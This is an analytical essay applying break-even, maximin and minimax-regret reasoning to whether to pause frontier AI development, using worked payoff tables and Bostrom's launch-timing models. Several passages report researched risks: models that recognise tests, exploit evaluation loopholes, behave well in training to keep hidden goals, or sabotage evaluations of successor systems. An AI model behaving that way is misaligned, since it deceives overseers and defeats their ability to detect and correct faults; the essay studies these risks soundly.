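# Maximin, minimax regret and break-even probabilities for decisions under uncertainty about alignment difficulty

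## The choice between pausing and pressing on when alignment difficulty is unknown

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody knows how hard this will be for superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Companies and governments still have to choose between pressing on, which means continuing to develop the most advanced ("frontier") systems at the present pace, and pausing that development for a time to work on safety. Pausing would give up years of benefits for nothing if alignment is easy, but pressing on could end in human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI if alignment is hard.

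Decision theory offers several rules for choosing between pausing and pressing on without knowing how hard alignment is. The rules can disagree, and none has become standard for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the choice of a decision-making approach as an unresolved question because the uncertainty is high and many of the effects are hard to measure.

### What would make alignment easy or hard

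Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. "Robustly" matters because a system can behave well in every situation its developers tried and badly in the next one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a small example in the *International AI Safety Report*. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The intended goal (get the coin) and the unintended one (go to that spot) had produced identical behaviour during training, so the researchers could not tell from good training results which goal the agent had acquired.

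Misalignment can also begin with the goal developers set. They often have to reward a stand-in for what they want, such as a human evaluator's approval. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

How serious such faults are depends on whether developers can find and remove them. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. At the easy end, the training methods available in 2023 would largely suffice. In the middle, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. At the hard end, nobody can control a system more capable than humanity, and the only safe course is not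 to build one.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later essay by Evan Hubinger (2025) of the same company, uses historical comparisons to distinguish a "steam engine" world from an "Apollo" world. In the steam-engine world, developers need only train away bad behaviour that they can readily detect, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. In the Apollo world, alignment is far harder, and Hubinger thinks little evidence so far rules this world out.

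There is a case for optimism. Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that parts of the problem are proving easier than researchers had feared. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Hubinger's essay goes further and argues that today's systems already provide evidence about the difficult parts of the problem, since they show that intelligence need not take the form of ruthless optimisation. The dispute is therefore more about how well current models' behaviour predicts that of much more capable ones than about the current behaviour itself.

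### Why the answer may come too late

Some of the problems that would make alignment hard appear only at high capability, and oversight is the clearest example. As long as a person can read a record of what a system did and judge whether it was acceptable, developers can find a fault, correct it and check again. That method fails once the system's work is too complex for any reader to follow, because nobody can say with confidence which outputs were faulty. Anthropic compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Hubinger judged in November 2025 that developers had not really met this problem yet, since reviewers could still understand what models were doing. Transformer quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike making the same point, that work on models that are not really superhuman is alignment "on easy mode".

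Hubinger worries most about training systems on long-term tasks, such as running a business, which developers had barely begun to do when he wrote. Such training rewards a system for gathering resources and influence, which help with nearly any long-term aim. Enough of it could produce a system with stable long-term goals of its own. Whatever those goals were, the system would have reason to behave as its developers wish during training, so that training would not change its goals. Rewarding good behaviour would then no longer correct the system. Models trained in other ways may never show this fault, so their good behaviour is little evidence of whether it will arise in systems trained on long-term tasks.

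Tests that might reveal the danger are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the exploitation of loopholes as a reason to trust test results less. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines the transfer of AI research to AI agents, describes how misaligned agents could sabotage the evaluation of their successors, leading the developer to deploy a misaligned system by mistake. Anthropic made the more general point in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

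The published evidence does not settle the question. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. No study did well on external validity, the extent to which laboratory results carry over to real use. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to obtain externally valid results for the most dangerous properties. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and weak evidence from those models puts no upper bound on the danger from more capable ones.

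More evidence of the same kind may not help much. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses what econometricians call identification problems, in which uncertainty does not shrink as the sample grows. If a third of households refuse to answer a survey, asking more households at the same refusal rate reveals nothing about those that refuse. The paper's examples come from surveys and medical trials, but the evidence on alignment has a similar gap. More tests on systems that people can oversee do not show what happens with systems that they cannot oversee, unless one assumes that the two kinds of system are alike, which is what optimists and pessimists dispute.

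Present evidence is still of some use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that persistent trouble with deception or with reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how the task is marked) would point towards a hard problem, while remedies that keep working as models grow would point towards an easy one. Such signs can change the probability that alignment is hard without settling the question. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

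### Acts, states and payoffs

Dominitz and Manski describe, in general terms, the standard form decision theory gives such a choice. A decision maker faces a set of possible acts, *C*, and a set of possible states of nature, *S*, one of which is the true state. A function *w*(*c*, *s*) gives the value of act *c* in state *s*. A decision maker who knew the true state could simply pick the act with the highest value in that state.

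The acts are pressing on and pausing. The states are the hard world, in which building superintelligence at the present pace ends in catastrophe, and the easy world, in which it goes well. Which world we are in depends on the technology, not on the choice. Two states are a crude substitute for Anthropic's whole spectrum, but they are enough to show the conflict. The table below is the worked example throughout.

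| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pressing on | 100 | 0 |
| Pausing | 90 | 60 |

The payoff scale runs from 0, for extinction or permanent loss of control, to 100, for aligned superintelligence without delay. Pressing on leads to one or the other, depending on how difficult alignment is.

Pausing in the easy world yields 90. Superintelligence would have been aligned without the pause, so the pause only delays it, and the missing 10 points are the loss from that delay. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through a proposed treaty to halt development, lists the kinds of loss that belong here: forgone economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and the risk of falling behind nations that do not halt. For someone who maximises expected value, the delay is exactly as bad as a 10 percent chance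 of catastrophe, since a gamble with a 90 percent chance of 100 and a 10 percent chance of 0 is also worth 90. A reader who thinks a few years' delay is much less bad than that should put a number nearer 100 in the cell.

The 60 takes more explaining, because a pause in the hard world may or may not work. The table assumes a two-in-three chance that the extra time makes alignment succeed, which gives the same delayed success as before, worth 90. In the remaining third of cases the pause fails, development resumes, and the result is 0. Writing *s* for the chance that a pause rescues the situation (from here on *s* has only this meaning), the payoff is

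*s* × 90 + (1 − *s*) × 0 = 2/3 × 90 + 1/3 × 0 = 60.

A pause might fail by slowing the alignment research it was meant to allow. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports an argument that this research advances mostly because frontier AI advances, since researchers both study frontier systems and use them as tools. A pause might also be too short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which favours a halt, argues that governments should prepare for a long one because experts differ so widely on how hard alignment is. If Anthropic's most pessimistic scenario is true, any pause that ends, however long, only postpones the catastrophe.

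A decision maker can check for dominance before turning to any disputed rule. One act weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. According to Dominitz and Manski, there is close to a consensus that nobody should choose an act they know to be dominated. Neither act in the standing table is dominated, because pressing on is better in the easy world, by 100 to 90, and pausing is better in the hard world, by 60 to 0.

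If delay did not lower the payoff in the easy world, pausing would match pressing on there at 100 and still beat it in the hard world, so pausing would dominate. If a pause had no chance of working, both acts would yield 0 in the hard world and pausing would still yield less in the easy one, so pressing on would dominate. The dilemma exists only for people who believe both that delay lowers the payoff in the easy world and that it might help in the hard one. They need a further rule to weigh a loss of 10 in the easy world against a gain of 60 in the hard one.

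All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the losses from delay or the chance that a pause would work, so later sections change the figures to see which ones affect the conclusion.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

The choice of a rule depends largely on what the decision maker knows about the probability of the hard world. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies this distinction to government in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Under risk, a regulator can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, as with an activity known to kill one participant in 100,000. Under Knightian uncertainty, which economists also call "ambiguity" or "deep uncertainty", the regulator can list the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Under ignorance, the regulator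 cannot even list the outcomes. The standing table assumes that the decision maker can at least do that.

Bounded uncertainty lies between risk and pure Knightian uncertainty, and it means the regulator knows only a range for the probability of a hard world. The regulator might be confident that the probability is between 10 and 20 percent but have no grounds for favouring any figure in that range. This is practically the same as risk when the range is very narrow, and practically the same as knowing nothing when it runs from 1 to 99 percent. A range can still be enough to decide on if the same act is better at every probability within it.

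Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On this view, people's choices reveal those probabilities, so a government that presses on has in effect judged the hard world unlikely enough to justify doing so. Sunstein accepts that choices can reveal subjective probabilities but denies that this makes them well founded. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could be induced to name the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the answer. Sunstein sees the probability that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years as a similar case, though he also thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is fairly rare in regulation. Whether the available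 estimates of a hard world are more trustworthy than the one about Norway is an empirical question.

The main decision rules differ in how much one must know to use them. Maximizing expected value means picking the act with the highest probability-weighted sum of payoffs, which requires a payoff for every act in every state and a probability for every state. Maximin picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad, and requires only a list of states and a ranking of outcomes. Minimax regret compares each act with the best act in each state and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. It requires payoffs whose differences can be compared, but no probabilities. Robust decision making tests policies over many plausible futures to find those that do acceptably in most of them. It requires a model to generate the futures and a standard for what is acceptable.

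In the standing table, though, even maximin and minimax regret rely on one probability, because the 60 includes the two-in-three chance that a pause works. A decision maker who also could not estimate that chance would have to split the hard world into two states, one in which a pause succeeds and one in which it fails. Pausing would then yield 90 in the first and 0 in the second, so its worst outcome would be as bad as that of pressing on.

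## How to calculate the probability of a hard world above which caution pays

A decision maker who maximises expected value needs to know only whether the probability of a hard world is above or below the break-even probability, *p*\*, at which pausing and pressing on have equal expected value. Because *p*\* depends only on the payoffs, two people can agree on it even if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

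### Deriving the threshold

Write *p* for the probability of the hard world. In the standing table, pressing on has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*, and pausing has 90 × (1 − *p*) + 60 × *p*. Compared with pressing on, pausing loses 10 points with probability 1 − *p* and gains 60 with probability *p*. The two acts are worth the same when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

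60*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so 70*p* = 10 and *p* = 1/7, or about 14 percent.

If the probability of a hard world is 10 percent, pressing on has a higher expected value than pausing (90 versus 87), but at 20 percent pausing is better (84 versus 80).

For other payoffs, let *c* be what a pause costs in the easy world and *b* what it saves in the hard world. Pausing pays when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

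*p* > *c*/(*c* + *b*) = *p*\*.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *c* gives 1/(1 + *b*/*c*), so only the ratio of *b* to *c* matters. We need to judge how many times larger the saving is than the cost, but we don't need to put an absolute value on superintelligence or extinction. If the two are equal, *p*\* is 50 percent. At six to one, as in the standing table, it is 14 percent, and at 99 to one it is 1 percent. As the saving grows without limit, *p*\* approaches zero, which leads to the objection that tiny probabilities decide everything.

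Pauker and Kassirer introduced the same formula to medicine, where it is called the threshold model. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) state that a doctor who can do no more tests should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm to one who does not. The threshold depends on the illness. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

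The formula works only if *b* and *c* are both positive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. If a pause made the hard world worse, *b* would be negative, and no probability of a hard world could justify a pause that also made the easy world worse.

### How the rescue chance moves the threshold

In the standing table *b* is 90*s*, where *s* is the rescue chance, so the threshold becomes

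*p*\* = 10/(10 + 90*s*).

When *s* is 2/3, the threshold is 10/70, or 14 percent. When *s* is 1/10, it is 10/19, or 53 percent. The delay still loses 10 points, but a pause that fails nine times out of ten saves only 9 points in the hard world instead of 60, so the hard world has to be much more likely to justify pausing. With *s* held at 2/3, the threshold also reaches 53 percent if the delay loses about 43 points. A sceptic who thinks a pause would lose 10 points and work one time in ten should therefore demand the same probability of a hard world as one who thinks it would lose about 43 points and work two times in three.

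The table gives *p*\* for other combinations. Delayed success is worth 100 − *c* throughout, so *b* = *s*(100 − *c*).

| Cost of delay (*c*) | *s* = 1/10 | *s* = 1/3 | *s* = 2/3 | *s* = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9% | 3% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 53% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 20 | 71% | 43% | 27% | 20% |

In medicine, the counterpart to the rescue chance is a treatment's efficacy. In one version of their formula, Djulbegovic and colleagues set the threshold at the treatment's harm divided by the product of its efficacy and the damage the untreated disease would do, so halving the efficacy doubles the threshold. They also count the harm of treatment for every patient, sick or well. The standing table is more favorable to pausing, because a pause that ends in catastrophe scores 0, with no further deduction for the delay. If the delay subtracted 10 points in every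 case, the threshold would rise only from 14 to 15 percent at *s* = 2/3, but from 53 to 100 percent at *s* = 1/10.

Pessimism about alignment therefore has two opposing effects. It raises *p*, which favours pausing, but someone who thinks the problem nearly insoluble will usually also think that extra time would not help much, which lowers the rescue chance, *s*. Someone who puts *p* at 50 percent and *s* at 1/10 should press on, by a small margin, while someone much more hopeful, who puts them at 20 percent and 2/3, should pause.

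Solving the inequality for *s* also gives the smallest rescue chance that would justify a pause. With *c* at 10, this is (1 − *p*)/(9*p*). The minimum is a third if a hard world is 25 percent likely, and about 11 percent if it is 50 percent likely. One commenter in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, put the chance of extinction or lost control at 98 percent if the major laboratories continue as they have. Someone that pessimistic has so little to lose from a pause that a rescue chance of about a quarter of one percent is enough, and doubts about whether the pause would work hardly matter.

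Estimates of *s* itself are scarce. The nearest thing to one comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2040*, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on us under current conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent if the scenario's plan goes ahead. If both figures refer to the same kind of outcome and the plan causes no catastrophes of its own, a fall from 50 percent to 15 percent means that the plan rescues 70 percent of hard worlds, or more if the starting figure is above 50 percent. This is close to the two thirds in the standing table, but it applies to a decade-long, verified agreement between the two countries, which he and his co-authors think only 5 to 20 percent likely to happen.

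A pause that takes place, with all its harms, and then fails raises the threshold. Low odds of getting an agreement do not raise it by themselves, because an attempt that fails before any pause begins loses almost nothing in the easy world and saves nothing in the hard one, so *c* and *b* shrink together and their ratio stays the same. Several commenters on *AI 2040* expect a pause to begin and then fail. One argues that limits on large data centres would leave researchers free to discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, though a reply points out that the plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress. Another suspects that we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

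The LessWrong essay *Pausing AI is positive expected value* gives an example in which delay loses very little. It gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70 percent chance if it is delayed until 2100, and it sets the loss from those 66 years at 1 percent of the value of success. Here *c* is 1 and *s* is 0.4, because the pause removes 20 of the 50 percentage points of risk. The threshold is then about 2.5 percent, far below the essay's own estimate of 50 percent.

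The essay overstates its case when it concludes that no reasonable choice of numbers would favour pressing on. A commenter objects that civilisation might permanently collapse for other reasons during the pause, and the author doubts that this would change the result. But if other disasters had a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing such a collapse, the risk over 66 years would be more than 6 percent. That would raise *c* from 1 to about 7 and the threshold from 2.5 percent to between 16 and 17 percent. The author, who puts the danger at 50 percent, should still want the pause. But the essay is addressed to anyone who puts the danger at 5 percent or more, and a reader at 5 percent should then press on. That reader also can't follow the essay's advice to add 20 points to their initial chance of success, because they have only 5 points left to add.

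### What the calculation leaves out

Evidence about alignment can reverse the decision without changing *p*, the probability of a hard world, because difficulty varies within the hard world. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that alignment is easy, a 20 percent chance that it is hard but a pause would solve it, and a 10 percent chance that nothing would. Then *p* is 30 percent and *s* is 2/3, so pausing is better. Now suppose new research shifts 15 percentage points from the soluble case to the hopeless one. Although *p* is still 30 percent, *s* falls to 1/6 and the threshold rises to 40 percent, so pressing on is better.

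The threshold also depends on what "hard" means. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting in medicine, which happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent and then include that outcome in both the probability and the payoffs. The hard world is likewise defined by its outcome, as the world in which the present pace ends in catastrophe. Suppose instead that "hard" means technically difficult, and that catastrophe follows in only half of such cases. Pausing would then prevent less harm in the average hard case, and the threshold would double to 29 percent. The two thresholds are equivalent, because a 29 percent chance of technical difficulty would then mean a 14 percent chance of catastrophe. The mistake is to compare an estimate of the probability of catastrophe with the threshold for technical difficulty.

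A single *p*\* is not enough to choose the length of a pause either. Suppose a one-year pause lowers the score by 1 point and has a one-third chance of rescue, while a ten-year pause lowers it by 10 and has a two-thirds chance. The ten-year pause is better than pressing on whenever *p* is above 14 percent. But it scores 9 points lower than the one-year pause in the easy world and 27 points higher in the hard one, so it is the better of the two pauses only when *p* is above 25 percent. A government that puts the probability of the hard world at 20 percent would pause for too long if it looked only at the 14 percent threshold.

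Those rescue chances may be too high for the short pause. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough, since developers may have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence. He thinks even a decade might not be enough if people did all the research, but finds it plausible that the problem would take a few years with help from a very large number of fast, aligned AI researchers. If he is right, the rescue chance stays near zero for short pauses and rises steeply for longer ones, so a short pause could have a higher threshold than a long one.

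The table leaves out rivals. If one country pauses and another continues, the hard world can still end in catastrophe, so *s* depends on the rival's conduct as well as on the technology. Kokotajlo thinks a unilateral slowdown by the United States would still have some value, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. He is more worried about an agreement that collapses, because computing power would keep accumulating while it lasted and the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much. His team proposes that, if the deal breaks down, governments destroy the data centres built after it was made.

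### Break-even analysis in regulation

Regulators use a similar calculation when they cannot measure a rule's benefits. In Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to ask how small the unmeasured benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its costs. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) says this method, called break-even analysis, is standard practice in the federal government. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews regulations, and in the article he tries to establish when the method helps and when it only makes a guess look rigorous.

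Break-even analysis helps most when an agency knows a floor or a ceiling for the benefits. If a rule costs $200 million a year and its benefits are worth at least that much, the agency can go ahead without knowing how much more they are worth. In later work Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which part of the range is likelier, but the regulation is still worthwhile because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, regulators should not ban a technology that does $500 million of harm and brings between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits.

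For rare disasters, the missing number is often a probability. In one of Sunstein's examples, a $5 billion regulation meant to prevent a $1 trillion financial crisis breaks even if it lowers the chance of a crisis by 0.5 percentage points, or 1 in 200. That reduction is the probability of a crisis multiplied by the probability that the rule would stop it, which correspond to *p* and *s*. If the rule would stop only one crisis in ten, a crisis must be 5 percent likely for the rule to break even. Sunstein also describes an agency that wants airport scanners costing $900 million and argues that a single terrorist attack could cost far more. That potential loss justifies the scanners only if they are likely enough to prevent an attack.

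A low threshold can look more persuasive than it is. The Justice Department defended a rule against prison rape by calculating that it would pay for itself if it prevented 1,671 of some 260,000 cases a year, less than 1 percent. Sunstein broadly approves, but he says the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least that many. He is also wary of very small units. For a rule on wheelchair access to toilets, the department divided a yearly shortfall of $32.6 million by 677 million uses and found that users would have to value the improvement at just under 5 cents a visit. Another part of the rule came to about $2.20 a visit, which also sounds trivial, but Sunstein points out that an employee who makes 600 visits a year at $2 each accounts for $1,200. Defenders of an AI pause could make its cost look small in the same way by quoting it per person per day, and opponents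 could do the same to its benefit.

When an agency has neither a floor nor a ceiling, Sunstein suggests comparing the benefit with something that already has an official value, such as the $9 million that US agencies then used for a statistical life. If no comparison helps, the agency can offer only what he calls a conditional justification, a statement of what would have to be true for the benefits to exceed the costs. He says an agency that spends $500 million to reduce the risk of a financial crisis by an unknown amount is opting for precaution, relying on a hunch or simply stating its conclusion. He still sees some use in the exercise, because it exposes the assumptions to criticism and lets the agency check them later.

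For AI, the analogue of a floor is the bottom of a range for *p*. With the standing payoffs, a government confident that *p* is between 20 and 60 percent should pause, and one confident that it is between 1 and 10 percent should press on. A range from 5 to 40 percent contains the threshold, so it doesn't determine the choice. The threshold is also uncertain. If delay might lose between 5 and 20 points, and the rescue chance might be between one third and two thirds, *p*\* could be anywhere from 7 to 43 percent. A government has a clear answer only if its whole range for *p* lies outside that band.

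Sunstein's later work gives a case in which break-even analysis fails completely. A technology's harms and benefits each range from zero to $900 billion or far more, the harms could include human extinction, and nobody can assign probabilities to any of these outcomes. Break-even analysis can then give only a conditional justification. For the standing table, a pause would be justified if the hard world is more than 14 percent likely, provided that the delay lowers the payoff by no more than 10 points and has at least a two-in-three chance of working.

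## What published models give as the acceptable risk

The standing table uses assumed values for how much a pause would lose in the easy world and save in the hard one. Several published models estimate these amounts from death rates, economic growth or the value of the long-term future. The acceptable risks they give range from less than 1 percent to 97 percent. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about whose lives count and what waiting would achieve, and little from assumptions about how hard alignment is.

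### Launching now or never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Bostrom therefore rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting standpoint), whereas an impersonal standpoint would also count everyone who might live in the future.

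The simplest model in the paper has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Writing *x* for the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

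(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

This is the break-even formula with "never launch" in place of "pause". Refusing to launch loses 1,360 years if the launch would have succeeded and saves 40 if it would have failed, so the break-even probability of failure is 1,360/1,400, or 97 percent.

Bostrom also gives a general version. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better when

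*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the threshold rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. It depends far more on the length of life. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, perhaps because it could not stop ageing, the threshold would be 33 percent. Life would also have to become ten times as good for the threshold to reach 93 percent.

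Bostrom calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative because it does not account for reductions in accidents and infections, or for more radical possibilities such as uploading minds to computers. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also says he picked the figure somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

The model does not include the option of pausing, so its 97 percent threshold is not an argument against a pause. A person who would rather launch at 90 percent risk than never launch could still prefer to wait ten years if waiting would lower the risk to 30 percent.

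### Choosing when to launch

Bostrom's second model adds the choice of when to launch. Until the launch, everyone has a 2.5 percent (1/40) chance of dying each year. Meanwhile, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the share of people who die that year.

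Suppose the risk now is 50 percent. If research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, a year's wait raises the chance of success from 50 to 50.5 percent. That is a proportional gain of 1 percent, too little to make up for the 2.5 percent of people who die waiting. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the chance of success rises from 50 to 55 percent, a proportional gain of 10 percent, and the wait is worth it. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, until the gain no longer covers the deaths. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date gives the level of risk at which that happens:

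(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If research removes a fraction *g* of the risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). For *g* = 10 percent, *r* is 0.105 and the launch threshold is 19 percent. The table below gives the threshold for each rate of progress and the best waiting time from several starting risks.

| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk is at or below | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
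|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 97% | now | now | now | now | now |
| 0.1% | 93% | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
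| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with one correction. The paper gives a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year. A commenter who rebuilt the model found that the wait should be 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result.

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an early launch. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is zero if research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, because people die faster than safety improves. The best wait rises to 9.4 years if research removes 10 percent a year, then falls to about a year at 99 percent, because research soon removes most of the risk it can. The best wait is several decades only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

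The acceptable risk in this model therefore ranges from 0.5 to 97 percent, depending on how quickly safety research would reduce the starting risk. Nobody has measured that rate. It plays the same role as the rescue chance in the standing table, and an error in it can matter more than an error in the starting risk.

The rule is to launch when the risk reaches a certain level, so someone who repeats the calculation a year later gets a wait one year shorter. One commenter suspected that the model implies postponing the launch forever, because people alive next year will also have about 40 years left and will also want to wait. That would be true if the risk stayed the same. Bostrom thinks, however, that real institutions might keep putting the launch off.

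The model also implies that people should disagree about timing. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of up to 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 13 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of social welfare do, would therefore make the best launch date earlier.

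### Pausing after the system exists

Safety research may progress faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, since researchers could then study the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and the paper does not distinguish it sharply from superintelligence.

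In the paper's main schedule, research reduces risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI is available, and at 25 percent a year for the following year. The rate then falls to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and to 2 percent after that. If AGI were available today with a 50 percent risk, and later progress followed the 5 percent schedule, the best pause would last through the first two periods, about 16 months, and reduce the risk at launch to about 26 percent. With a starting risk of 5 percent, the best pause is less than four months, and with 80 percent or more it is a little over six years.

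Because research reduces risk fastest just after AGI arrives, it can be best to build AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is ten years away, the starting risk is 50 percent, and research removes 5 percent of the risk each year until AGI arrives. If developers could build AGI immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 16 months, which would bring the launch forward by 8.7 years.

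That advice rests on two assumptions that the evidence on alignment makes doubtful. The first is that researchers can keep a finished but possibly misaligned system in the laboratory without it doing harm there. The second is that they can trust what they learn from it, although models are already getting better at recognising tests. If the system could hide its faults, researchers might be most misled when they seemed to be making the fastest progress.

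Competition is a further difficulty. Bostrom favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a rival catches up. He also says that the leader, whoever it is, is a few months ahead. A 16-month pause would therefore probably need an agreement among competitors.

Bostrom also models safety tests. The developers start without knowing the risk and treat seven values from 1 to 99 percent as equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing raises expected utility in all eight of the paper's scenarios, by 0.06 to 3.58 percent, but it does not always make the launch safer. In one scenario it shortens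 the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The gain in utility comes from launching sooner when the test results suggest the system is safe. A system that could recognise a test and behave well during it would pass more often than its true risk implied, so developers who followed the same policy would launch too soon.

### Counting future generations

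The LessWrong essay that compares superintelligence in 2034 with superintelligence in 2100 takes the impersonal standpoint. It values success at $10²⁶, roughly the yearly output of a trillion present-day Earths. Waiting loses 1 percent of that, or $10²⁴, which covers the billions of people who would die of disease and old age in the meantime. Waiting is still better if it raises the chance of success from 50 to 70 percent, because the expected value is then about 69 percent of the $10²⁶ instead of 50 percent.

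The same probabilities give the opposite answer in Bostrom's timing model. At an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, only 19 percent of the people alive in 2034 would still be living in 2100. Launching in 2034 would give everyone alive that year an average of 700 more years (half of 1,400), while launching in 2100 would give them an average of about 220, even though the later launch would be safer. The essay and the paper can therefore reach different conclusions about the pause from the same facts about alignment, because four fifths of the people Bostrom counts would die before the safer launch.

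Bostrom also showed, in a 2003 paper, that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint if they lower the risk of extinction. He left that standpoint out of the 2026 paper for possible later work.

Waiting is not always better for future generations, because civilisation faces other dangers in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of deploying superintelligence against the continuing risk from threats it might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. In this model, the best time to deploy is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a safe deployment has fallen to the level of the yearly risk from those other threats.

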